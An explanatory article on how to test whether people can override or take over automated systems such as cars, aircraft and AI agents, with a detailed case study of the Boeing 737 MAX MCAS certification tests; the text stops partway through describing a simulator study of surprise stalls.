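# Testing Human Override and Emergency Takeover Under Degraded Sensing, Repeated Interventions and Ambiguous Alerts

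## What it means to test whether a person can take over

Human override is the ability of a person to stop, correct or replace what an automated system is doing. Pilots have it over autopilots, control room crews over the automatic systems of a nuclear plant, and drivers over cars that steer themselves. Remote staff have a version of it over driverless taxis, and computer users over AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as writing and running code with little supervision. When engineers argue that such a system is safe enough to use, they often rely partly on a person being able to step in if it fails. Some laws now require such a person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards.

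An override can be as small as pressing a stop button or refusing a command that an AI agent proposes. A takeover is an override in which the person assumes continuous control and has to keep it, as when a driver takes the wheel at 120 km/h. Some systems issue a takeover request, a signal that the person should assume control (UN vehicle rules call it a transition demand). A silent failure occurs without any warning from the system, so the person has to discover it unaided.

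It is fairly easy to show that an override works in good conditions, but real failures tend to happen in worse ones. Sensing may be degraded, meaning that the machine, the operator or both have data that is missing, wrong or conflicting. The operator may already have stepped in a dozen times on the same shift. The alert may be ambiguous, meaning that it fits several causes, conflicts with other warnings or does not show which action to take first.

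### The mechanism and the person

"The driver can always take over" combines a claim about the mechanism with a claim about the person. It means that the automation disengages when the driver presses the brake, and that the driver will notice soon enough that it is time to brake.

Engineers can settle most of the mechanism claim at a test bench. They press the disconnect switch a thousand times, measure the delay, cut a wire and check that the fallback engages. Knowing what is coming doesn't change how the switch works, but it does change how a person responds, so a demonstration by a well-briefed engineer is weak evidence about a driver who is watching a film.

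Gaube and colleagues make the same division, writing that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise that action is necessary and the control to carry it out. Without the control, they warn, an organisation creates an illusion of human control, in which people bear responsibility for harm they cannot prevent. The opposite failure, in which the switch works but the person doesn't realise it is time to use it, is harder to spot because the equipment will pass every inspection.

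They also distinguish handover, where a person takes over because the system has failed or reached the limit of its competence, from error detection, where the person must identify bad behaviour and decide whether to override it. Error detection often gives the tester no clear starting point, unlike a handover that begins with a takeover request.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes a car that is parking itself and rolls towards the unprotected soil around a tree. The driver has a working way to stop it. But to intervene well, Herrmann argues, the driver should know whether a camera under the car is dirty, whether the car lacks the right sensors for the situation, or whether it has good data and is misinterpreting it. Herrmann also distinguishes an emergency stop, which ends the process, from an intervention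 after which the automation resumes. In the second case, the mechanism must also let the user tell who is in control again.

### Where a takeover can break

Nuclear safety analysts have long split human actions into stages to study how each one fails. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus, 2020) describes a method that US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff developed for estimating operator error. The method models an action as detection, understanding, decisionmaking and execution, plus coordination when several teams must work together. A critical task fails if any of the functions it requires fails.

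To take over, a person must notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, act, and confirm that the action had the intended effect. Confirming is a separate step because a person can press the right button and still not be in control. The automation may not have disengaged, or may have switched itself back on, and only a check will reveal this.

Degraded sensing can disrupt a takeover near its start and near its end. If the sensor that should trigger the warning fails, the person may have nothing to notice. If two instruments disagree, the person notices at once but loses time working out which to believe. After acting, the person may look for confirmation on the instrument that was wrong. The way a test produces the fault therefore matters. Source-level fault injection causes the underlying fault, so all its side effects appear, including the misleading ones,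 while blanking one display imitates only one symptom.

Ambiguous alerts usually leave noticing intact, since a loud alarm is hard to miss. The damage comes at the next two links, where the person has to work out what the alarm means and which action to take. A flight simulator study by Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, contains a neat case in which a sensor fault and a misleading alert arrive together. Shortly after take-off a bird hits the angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. A stall alarm sounds and the control column shakes, and both continue. The aircraft is flying normally. The scenario called for no intervention, so the pilot's task was to recognise a false alarm and carry on round the circuit. (False readings from the same kind of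 sensor played a part in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.)

Repeated interventions are trickier because they can bias a measurement in either direction. Tired or busy people notice less and check less. In work with AI agents, this decline is called approval fatigue, where people scrutinize requests for permission less as they answer more of them. But people also learn, and somebody who has taken over nine times in an afternoon may be very quick the tenth time. Averaging over all ten will then make the system look better than it is if real drivers face the event once a year. Herrmann thinks it is better to replace or reconfigure a system if users routinely have to intervene.

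### How fast, how well and how often

Takeover time runs from the request, or from the first cue if there is no request, to the person's first deliberate control action. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on takeovers in cars in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and found that researchers interpret the international standard's phrase "start of manual driving" in two ways. Some measure until the hands return to the wheel. Others measure until the first conscious input, typically a steering movement of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. Liang and colleagues prefer the conscious input, partly because the time to get hands on the wheel hardly changes between scenarios. Returning the hands to the wheel is close to a reflex, so its timing is not very informative about whether the driver has understood anything.

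The time budget runs from the first usable cue to the moment when a correct action comes too late. If the driver never responds, some vehicles fall back on a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop.

Takeover quality describes how well the person controls the system after taking over, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators in use for takeover outcomes. A popular one is the minimum time to collision, the smallest number of seconds that separated the car from a crash. A driver can score well on it by braking abruptly, even though abrupt braking is a poor result by another standard.

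Override reliability brings speed and correctness together. It is the probability that the right action is completed within the time budget, under stated conditions. The nuclear method supplies a way to calculate it. Xing and colleagues write P<sub>c</sub> for the probability that a person fails through an error of detection, understanding, decision or execution, and P<sub>t</sub> for the probability that time runs out. Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024), in *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*, describe the latter as the probability that the time a task requires exceeds the time available before undesired consequences occur. The total probability of failure is

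1 − (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>t</sub>),

so override reliability is (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>t</sub>). If operators choose the wrong action 5% of the time and run out of time 10% of the time, reliability is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. The multiplication treats the two failures as independent once the conditions are fixed. Time pressure also causes mistakes, and the method handles this by including it among the factors that raise P<sub>c</sub>.

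The required time in this formula is the time to finish the job. Takeover time ends much earlier, at the first deliberate input. When Liang and colleagues compared takeover times with the budgets that researchers recommended, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average and the budgets allowed another 6 seconds, so most of the budget is for what the driver does after that first input.

Average takeover times also hide the slow takeovers that lead to accidents. One earlier analysis that Liang and colleagues discuss covered 520 takeover cases and found a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with the means of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The overall mean is well below the 7-second budget that many experiments use, but takeover times are typically right-skewed, with most drivers clustered at the fast end and a long tail of slow ones.

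Two groups of drivers can have the same mean takeover time even though many more drivers in one group take over too late. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a standard right-skewed curve, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. If the standard deviation is 1 second, about 2 drivers in 1,000 take longer than 7 seconds. If it is 1.8 seconds, about 31 in 1,000 do, more than ten times as many. Both standard deviations are within the range in the studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate.

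Takeover time also depends on how much time the driver is given. In one experiment in the same review, drivers with a 3-second budget took 2.07 seconds on average, and drivers with an 11-second budget took 3.47. A much earlier request may not help, because drivers may take it for a false alarm when nothing on the road seems wrong yet.

### Why most alarms can be false

A false alarm is a warning or takeover request with no event behind it. A hit is a warning with a real event behind it, and a miss is a real event that produced no warning. Engineers usually describe a warning system by its hit rate (the share of real events that trigger it) and its false-alarm rate (the share of uneventful occasions that trigger it). The operator instead experiences the share of alarms that are genuine, which depends heavily on how rare real events are.

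Take a warning system that detects 99% of real events and has a false-alarm rate of only 1%. Let a real event occur in 1 of every 1,000 opportunities. Over 100,000 opportunities the count looks like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real event | 99 hits | 1 miss | 100 |
| No event | 999 false alarms | 98,901 correct silences | 99,900 |

The operator hears 1,098 alarms, of which 99 are genuine, or about 9%. The share is this low even though the detector is working properly, because uneventful occasions outnumber real events by 999 to 1, and even a 1% false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than hits. To make half of the alarms genuine, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about a tenth of its value without losing any hits.

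Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that because collisions are rare, only a small proportion of collision alarms in cars will represent real ones, however good the sensor. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how designers who fear a miss set the threshold low. The alarm then sounds at the slightest deviation, which makes the proportion of real alarms even smaller.

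Operators of such a system learn that most alarms are false and may stop responding to them, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments on this effect with 256 people, who ran a simulated chemical plant while doing other tasks. The detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate stayed the same, but the frequency of real faults varied by group, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were genuine. When participants couldn't check an alarm, those in the 10% group ended up answering about 16% of alarms, while those in the 70% and 90% groups answered nearly all of them.

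It would be unfair to call this carelessness, because the experiment penalised a missed fault and a needless response equally, which made ignoring every alarm the best available strategy whenever fewer than half were genuine. In general, answering an alarm is worthwhile if the chance that it is real, times the harm from a miss, exceeds the chance that it is false, times the harm from a needless response. If 9% of alarms are genuine, a miss has to be about ten times as harmful as a needless response for answering to be worthwhile. A crash does far more harm than ten needless touches of the brake, so a driver ought to answer. But drivers experience needless braking every week and may never experience a crash.

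Manzey and colleagues then let participants check each alarm against the underlying data, which took about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost vanished. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, people checked most of them, and nearly doubling the time a check took made little difference. But when participants were given another task, the group with 10% genuine alarms went back to ignoring most of them. The participants were mostly paid students in short sessions with an alarm or an all-clear every ten seconds, so the percentages won't carry over to a cockpit. The pattern still matters for testing because it suggests that the stresses compound. Checking protects people against bad alarms, but degraded sensing can take away the data they would check, and repeated interventions use up the time for checking. Testing one stress at a time could therefore show that each is tolerable but miss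 their combined effect.

More recent work on driving shows that false alarms can erase the value of a warning even when most warnings are right. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed drivers dashcam clips and asked them to respond to hazards. When every clip contained a hazard, a beep sped up their responses by roughly 400 milliseconds at best. When half the clips were harmless and some beeps were false, the beep gave no benefit on real hazards, even for a group whose beeps were right 80% of the time. This result looks less favorable to unreliable warnings than the chemical plant result, where people followed alarms that were 70% genuine, probably because these drivers could see the road and spotted the hazards well without help, so they had little to gain from an unreliable beep.

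### Scripted trials and surprise trials

In a scripted trial the operator knows roughly what will happen and when, while in a surprise trial the event contradicts what the operator has been led to expect. Researchers have suspected for decades that the two produce different results. *Performance Recovery Following Startle*, an old US government laboratory report on sudden aircraft emergencies, noted that it was commonly accepted that people respond more slowly to unexpected events than to comparable ones they anticipate, but that data were scarce.

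In a scripted trial, the operator knows in advance what will happen. A pilot who knows that an engine will fail after take-off has already noticed, understood and decided before the failure occurs, so the trial measures only the action. This is a reasonable way to check that the controls work and that the pilot has the skill, but it leaves out the earlier stages, which degraded sensing and ambiguous alerts make harder.

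Surprise is easy to confuse with startle. Surprise is a mismatch between an event and what the person expected, and it makes them try to work out what is going on. Startle is a reflex, such as a blink or a flinch, that occurs within about a tenth of a second of a sudden, intense stimulus. A stress response may follow if the threat persists. A thunderclap in a forecast storm can startle a pilot without much surprising them, whereas a pilot is surprised but not startled when an instrument quietly goes blank.

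Chen and colleagues tried to separate startle from surprise. Their 26 professional pilots each flew eight short scenarios, including the false stall alarm, while sorting spoken numbers into odd and even, a side task that shows how much mental capacity is left over. Pilots rated their startle and surprise on five-point scales. Each extra point of startle was associated with responses about 49 milliseconds slower, but surprise had no significant effect of its own.

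This is weak evidence that surprise does no harm. The side task measured spare capacity, and the study did not test whether surprised pilots chose the right recovery. Response times also varied much more with the kind of event than with the ratings. Responses were 0.46 seconds slower than on the runway after an engine failure, which required the pilot to act, but only 0.13 seconds slower in a normal take-off. The pilots had also heard definitions of startle and surprise beforehand, then flew eight scenarios in a row, most of which contained something odd. They had good reason to expect an event, even though they didn't know which one. The researchers added decoy rounds of the number task so that its start would not reveal when an event was coming.

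Airline pilots on a routine flight have no hint that a failure is coming, and it is hard to recreate that state of mind more than once. Someone who has met a false stall alarm in a simulator will probably recognise it the next time. The cleanest evidence about an unexpected failure therefore comes from first exposure, a participant's first encounter with that type of event in a study. Each participant can supply only one such observation per event type.

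## The Boeing 737 MAX certification test that left out the sensor failure

Lion Air flight 610 crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and the crashes killed 346 people. On both flights, a false reading from a single sensor triggered an automatic function that kept pushing the nose down, and the pilots had switches within reach that could stop it. Boeing had concluded from simulator tests that pilots could cope if the function activated wrongly, but those tests did not include the sensor failure that triggered it on both flights.

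### How MCAS worked

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX because its engines, which are larger than those on earlier 737s, tend to push the nose higher when it is already high. MCAS counteracts this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The stabilizer's angle sets the aircraft's trim, the attitude it holds when nobody pushes or pulls on the control column. If the stabilizer moves far enough nose-down, the pilot has to pull hard on the column to stay level.

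The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both foreign investigations and examined how Boeing had certified the system. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) gives the original logic, which ran as follows:

1. MCAS became active when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on speed. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough.
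2. It then moved the stabilizer nose-down. On the accident flights the first movement lasted nine or ten seconds.
3. If the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer back.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the electric trim switches on their control wheels.
5. If they did so and the reading stayed high, MCAS trimmed nose-down again 5 seconds later.

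This is reasonable behaviour if the sensor is right, because lowering the nose brings the reading down and MCAS stops. But if the sensor reads 20 degrees too high, the reading can stay above the threshold whatever the pilots do, and MCAS keeps reactivating.

The pilots also had two cutout switches on the control stand that disconnect the electric trim motor. These stop MCAS for good but also disable the pilots' own electric trim, so the crew has to turn the trim wheel by hand.

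### What Boeing simulated

In late 2012 Boeing put pilots into its full-motion engineering simulator to find out how serious an unwanted MCAS activation would be. Engineers commanded the stabilizer to move at the same rate and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and they felt the column getting heavier.

The engineers did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading. On a real 737 MAX, that reading also corrupts the airspeed and altitude readings on one side of the cockpit, which triggers the IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE alerts. It sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. The simulator pilots experienced none of these effects. Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to study the response to unwanted MCAS operation, whatever the cause.

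The pilots in these trials also let the stabilizer run to its limit and beyond before they recovered. That is a good way to test whether the aircraft is still controllable with the stabilizer badly out of position, but because the trial was scripted, it shows very little about how long an unsuspecting crew would take to notice.

In March 2016, Boeing raised the maximum stabilizer movement per MCAS activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees at low speed. Pilots flew the stronger version in the simulator and rated it a minor hazard at low speed. Boeing did not change the overall hazard class.

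### Four assumptions and a hazard class

Boeing made four assumptions about pilots when it judged these results:

- Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded input and can counteract it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Counteracting it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot acts immediately to get rid of heavy control forces, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
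- The crew follows the emergency procedures that it has memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions for flight controls on all its models, not only the MAX, and they were consistent with the rules and guidance of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. According to the trade publication AviTrader, Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds.

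Aircraft engineers classify failures by the harm they do. A catastrophic failure prevents continued safe flight and landing, and engineers have to show that it will happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. A major failure reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, and it may happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. A stabilizer that keeps running nose-down will crash the aircraft unless the pilots intervene, so the failure can be classed as major only if they reliably do. Boeing classed unwanted MCAS activation as major. It told the NTSB in 2019 that pilots would recognise the movement, could return to level flight with the column or the trim, and would respond to continuous movement with their existing procedure for a "runaway stabilizer".

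The hazard class, which rested on an untested assumption about pilots, then determined how much further analysis Boeing had to do. AirInsight, an aviation news site, reproduces the Indonesian investigators' finding that a major hazard did not require a failure modes and effects analysis, which traces the consequences of each component failure, or a fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to its causes. Either analysis would have been a natural place to discover that one broken sensor triggers MCAS and several alerts together.

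If the triggering failure may happen once in 100,000 flight hours, and a resulting crash no more than once in a billion, crews may fail to recover only once in 10,000 attempts, which means override must be 99.99% reliable. To demonstrate that with 95% confidence, Boeing would have needed roughly 30,000 crews to face the failure without a single loss. Nobody can run a test that large, which is a good reason not to base a hazard classification solely on the assumption that pilots will recover.

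### Three flights with a false reading

The aircraft that crashed as Lion Air 610 had flown from Denpasar to Jakarta the evening before with the same fault and a different crew. Mechanics had just replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor, and the replacement read about 21 degrees too high. The stick shaker started at take-off and continued for the whole flight, about 96 minutes. The captain compared his display with the first officer's and with the standby instrument, decided his own was wrong, and gave the first officer the controls. Then the aircraft began trimming itself nose-down. After it had done so three times, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold, and the captain used the cutout switches to stop it. A few minutes later he returned the switches to normal, but the trimming resumed almost at once, and he cut it off for the rest of the flight.

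The NTSB based its 2019 account on the preliminary accident reports, and evidence published since makes this rescue look less routine. A third pilot in the cockpit's spare seat warned the captain, who was reaching for a handbook, that the aircraft was diving. The captain also knew before take-off that mechanics had replaced the sensor. Even so, the automatic trimming did not stop until 2 minutes and 22 seconds after he made an urgency call to air traffic control.

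The override mechanism worked, and airline pilots who had not been told about MCAS were able to find it with all the alerts going. But the three flights give little evidence of how often crews would manage this. Even if they were a random sample, one success in three would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 1% and 91%, and they are not a random sample, since investigators examined them because of the crashes. A safety case also cannot count on a third pilot being aboard.

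The next crew didn't find out what this crew had learned. The captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light, but he left out the stick shaker and his use of the cutout switches.

On Lion Air 610 the next morning, the first nose-down movement lasted ten seconds, and the captain began to reverse it with electric trim eleven seconds after it started. The crew then extended the flaps, which disables MCAS, and kept them out for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated 26 times in the 6 minutes and 27 seconds before the recording ended, about once every 15 seconds.

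The captain countered the first 21 of these activations with the switches on his control wheel. Each correction brought the aircraft back under control, which may be why he never went further. The movement also stopped whenever he trimmed, so it didn't look much like a continuous runaway. Then he asked the first officer, who had been busy with checklists and radio calls, to take over. When MCAS activated again, the first officer trimmed back in bursts of one to four seconds, where the captain had mostly used three to nine. The trim went from 5.4 units to 0.3 in less than 50 seconds. Near the end, the first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force, more than the 75 pounds that certification rules allow for a brief two-handed pull.

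The NTSB reports only that the crew did not fully counter the last few activations. The timing of the handover suggests that this was because the captain had become quick through repetition, while his colleague had not had the practice. Even the captain's remedy could last only 5 seconds. An average response time over all 26 activations would look quite good despite the incomplete responses at the end.

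Ethiopian 302 had a larger sensor error. Shortly after take-off, the left reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right. The captain tried twice to engage the autopilot at 400 feet. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes this as inconsistent with an active stick shaker, though the training manual recommended automation to reduce workload in abnormal situations. The first nose-down movement came later, in manual flight, and lasted nine seconds. The captain began to trim back about three seconds after it ended, but only partly reversed it. After a second movement, the crew discussed the cutout switches and used them.

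Boeing's assessment relied on this action, but it didn't save the aircraft. The stabilizer was still too far nose-down when the crew disconnected the motor, so they had to keep pulling back on the control column, and they found that trimming by hand did not work. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder captured two short bursts of electric trim, which suggests somebody had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed nose-down again.

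### One fault, several alerts

These crews had a shaking column, two displays that disagreed and several alerts, but the alert on the screen led to a checklist for a different problem. On Lion Air 610, the captain called for the Airspeed Unreliable checklist, a correct response to IAS DISAGREE. The first officer took 72 seconds to find it, then read through it while MCAS repeatedly moved the stabilizer and controllers gave new headings. Nothing in the cockpit indicated that the pilots had to deal with the stabilizer first. The MAX's AOA DISAGREE alert, which would at least have named the sensor, was not available on this aircraft.

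The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once might affect pilots' responses. Sumwalt (2019), the board's chairman, told the US Senate in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* that the pilots had been uncertain how to prioritise the alerts. US rules already required alerts to be intelligible in all foreseeable conditions, "including conditions where multiple alerts are provided", but Boeing's test had not produced multiple alerts at once.

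A similar failure had occurred ten years earlier on an Airbus A330. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, became blocked. French investigators found that the crew could not quickly diagnose the blockage from the successive failure messages or connect the messages with the right procedure. They recommended that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) study a dedicated warning for such cases. The NTSB also compared the 737 MAX accidents with Flight 447. The cases differ in that Flight 447's autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly, whereas MCAS kept working against the 737 MAX pilots. But in both, one bad measurement affected several systems, each of which raised an alert about its own symptom.

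A Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) thesis by Perez Gago (2025) looked for wider patterns in final investigation reports from around the world for 2000 to 2024. Pilots were less likely to respond appropriately to failures of instruments and navigation, fuel systems and automatic flight systems than to other failures. An earlier study covering 1990 to 2000 also found poor responses to instrument and automatic flight failures, while responses to hydraulic and electrical failures had improved by the later period. Crew alerting system messages were associated with better responses to hydraulic and electrical failures, but made no substantial difference for instrument, fuel or automatic flight failures.

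Investigators rarely write a full report on a failure that a crew handled smoothly, so Perez Gago's percentages can't serve as estimates of override reliability. The contrast between systems is more informative. A message that a hydraulic pump has failed more or less describes the problem, but when a sensor fails, the aircraft may not detect which reading is wrong, and the crew then gets messages about the consequences. A manufacturer that tests its alerts only on simple failures will get an optimistic result.

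### Whether good airmanship should have been enough

Some people in aviation think this places too little blame on the pilots. The runaway stabilizer procedure existed before the MAX, pilots were supposed to know it by heart, and the crew from Denpasar did find the switches. A false stall warning is also survivable. Boeing's records list 30 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which the stick shaker activated. Crews turned back on 21, diverted on three and continued to their destination on five, and the outcome of one is unclear. According to FAA guidance on alerting, corrective actions normally come from procedures, training or "basic airmanship".

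The accident crews' performance gives the argument some support. The Lion Air first officer's training file contained remarks about stall recovery, situational awareness and a failure to identify the right emergency checklist. The Ethiopian crew left the engines at take-off thrust, and the trim wheel is much harder to turn by hand at high speed. They also appear to have switched the electric trim back on. In November 2018, after the first crash, the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual that told pilots to leave electric trim off for the rest of the flight.

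The official account of the second crash is disputed. In its final report, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down input from MCAS in response to the false reading. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces this finding. The NTSB (2022) then took the unusual step of publishing its own comments because the bureau had left them out of its report. Aviation Week criticized the investigation in an article titled *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. In AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, a former NTSB investigator said the crews' conduct was only part of the explanation. He had no doubt that MCAS played a major role and thought Boeing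 deserved the criticism it got.

One can accept that a better crew would have survived and still reject the certification argument, because a hazard class depends on what nearly all crews will do, including tired crews and those with weaknesses in their training records. Whether these particular pilots were to blame is a separate question that depends on what they should have done. The two Lion Air pilots were not beginners, with about 6,000 and 5,200 flying hours.

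The procedure also fit an MCAS failure less well than its defenders suggest. Boeing expected pilots to recognise *continuous* unwanted trim, but MCAS stopped whenever they trimmed against it. Before the first crash, neither the flight manual nor the training mentioned MCAS. The Ethiopian crew had the instructions issued after that crash and used the switches, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim and the switches disabled the easiest way to correct it. Airmanship can reasonably explain why some crews would cope, but it is no basis for assuming the 99.99% success rate that the hazard class needed.

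### What happened to the seven recommendations

The NTSB issued seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019, and the Indonesian investigators repeated them all a month later.

The first recommendation (A-19-10) was that wherever Boeing had assumed MAX pilots would respond immediately and correctly to an uncommanded control input, it should consider the effect of all possible alerts, then change the design, procedures or training as needed. The FAA required a redesign before it let the MAX fly again in November 2020. The new MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree, activates only once for each high reading, and can't move the stabilizer further than the pilots can counter with the column. Pilots also had to train for it in a simulator. EASA cleared the aircraft in January 2021 and allowed crews to silence a false stick shaker warning, which removes one of the distractions.

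The second recommendation (A-19-11) extended the same demand to every other US-certified transport aircraft. Progress on it is harder to see. A special committee reviewing the FAA's certification process had separately urged the agency to use multiple failure modes and realistic expectations of crew skills. The FAA (2022) answered that it would work with other countries to evaluate its existing regulations, policy and industry standards on the human-machine interface. The FAA's 2024 rule on system safety assessments deals mainly with hidden equipment failures and does not require manufacturers to revisit their old assumptions about pilots.

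In the third recommendation (A-19-12), the NTSB asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators to the problem. EASA, Canada and Brazil had by then begun their own examinations of the MAX, and they have since worked with the FAA on guidance for human factors testing.

The fourth and fifth recommendations (A-19-13 and A-19-14) asked for robust methods of validating assumptions about pilots, and for rules requiring manufacturers to use them. A joint study by the FAA and industry had pointed out the lack of such methods in 2002, seventeen years earlier. EASA's written guidance goes further than the FAA's, with detailed advice on tests built around realistic scenarios. It helps manufacturers find problems, but it falls short of a validated method for estimating how often crews will respond correctly.

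The last two (A-19-15 and A-19-16) called for design standards for diagnostic tools that show pilots which action comes first, and then for those tools to be installed. The US Congress acted on part of this in December 2020, when it required newly certified airliners to have alerting systems that help crews prioritise. Two years later it exempted the MAX 7 and MAX 10, which were still awaiting certification. In return, Boeing has to add a further source of angle-of-attack data and a way to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings, and fit both to MAX aircraft already in service. The remedy for the MAX family is therefore to reduce the number of misleading alerts, while pilots still have to do most of the diagnosis.

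### Choosing scenarios and pilots

EASA's AMC 25.1302 (AMC stands for "acceptable means of compliance") gives guidance on the equipment that flight crews use, and Amendment 28 describes a scenario-based approach. Representative pilots fly a realistic scenario, which can be a full flight, part of a flight or a single task, while observers watch how they use the cockpit. In principle, MCAS needed this kind of test, provided that the scenario starts from the failed sensor. If the engineers again begin with a moving stabilizer, the test will still omit the alerts that the failed sensor causes, even if the rest of the flight is more realistic.

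The choice of pilots matters too, and until recently manufacturers had little detailed advice about it. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) tried to fill the gap in December 2025 with *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests*, voluntary guidance from a working group of manufacturers chaired by a Boeing employee. The guidance grew out of the group's review of the MAX recommendations.

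For certification tests, GAMA ranks working airline pilots and other customers' pilots as the most suitable participants and development test pilots as the least. The order is roughly reversed in early design work, because test pilots are good at spotting defects in an unfinished system. Anyone who helped develop the design or write the scenario should not take part in the test. GAMA also wants a range of experience, with some pilots close to the minimum hours for the aircraft and others above 3,000. Both Lion Air pilots would have counted as experienced by that standard, so flying hours are a crude measure of skill.

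Participants need enough training that unfamiliarity can't explain a poor result. But GAMA warns that if the training dwells on one failure alert, crews may expect that failure in the test. If the test is about one pilot's response, a briefed colleague can sit in the other seat and keep the scenario on course. However, this would hide a breakdown between two pilots like the one that seems to have followed the handover on Lion Air 610.

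GAMA follows the European guidance and recommends testing with three to five flight crews, which may include the regulator's own pilots. It favours more than three when the design is novel, complex or highly integrated. Even a group this small is likely to expose serious confusion. If half of all crews would mishandle a failure, the chance of seeing at least one bad outcome is 97% with five crews and 88% with three. If Boeing had fed the false reading into its simulator and tested a handful of ordinary, unprepared crews, it would quite likely have seen the problem.

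But success by all five crews is weak evidence of reliability. If one crew in ten would fail, all five would still succeed 59% of the time. Five successes out of five establish with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above about 55%. Running the same people through many more failures adds no data on how pilots react the first time, and GAMA cautions that repeated demanding scenarios can tire airline pilots, reduce their confidence and teach them responses that would be wrong on the aircraft they normally fly.

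## Airline pilots facing expected and unexpected emergencies

Unlike the Lion Air and Ethiopian crews, the pilots in Boeing's simulator trials knew roughly what the stabilizer was about to do. Researchers can measure how much difference this knowledge makes by giving pilots the same emergency in an expected and an unexpected form.

In a 2013 study, Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots on expected and unexpected emergencies. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes the background to the study as a series of fatal accidents in which pilots had not applied skills they had learned in training. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* lists the three events in the test: an aerodynamic stall, low-level wind shear (an abrupt change of wind near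 the ground) and an engine failure on take-off.

*Test Pilot and Airline Pilot Differences in Facing Unexpected Events* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that airline pilots' reactions to emergencies in a familiar setting met accepted standards and varied little between pilots. When the emergencies came as a surprise, the pilots responded more slowly and followed procedures less correctly. The standardised checks that regulators require of airline pilots are closer to the familiar emergencies than to the surprise ones.

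Casner and his co-authors did not report a manipulation check, a measurement of whether the unexpected events surprised the pilots. Without one, it is hard to tell whether surprise, startle or some other difference between the two versions caused the poorer performance.

### The same stall, announced and unannounced

For *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues tested 20 airline pilots in a moving simulator at Soesterberg in the Netherlands. The pilots averaged about 7,000 flying hours.

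The emergency was a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The pilot has to lower the nose, even though the aircraft may already be sinking, and then level the wings. Each pilot had a briefing on the procedure and practised eight recoveries from stalls and unusual attitudes. An instructor repeated the last exercise until the pilot pushed the nose down quickly and firmly enough.

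Every pilot then faced the same stall twice, once announced and once unannounced. A strong tailwind cut airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator trimmed the nose up. None of the pilots noticed the trimming. Half flew the announced version first and half the unannounced version, so that practice would not favour either. The order made no significant difference.

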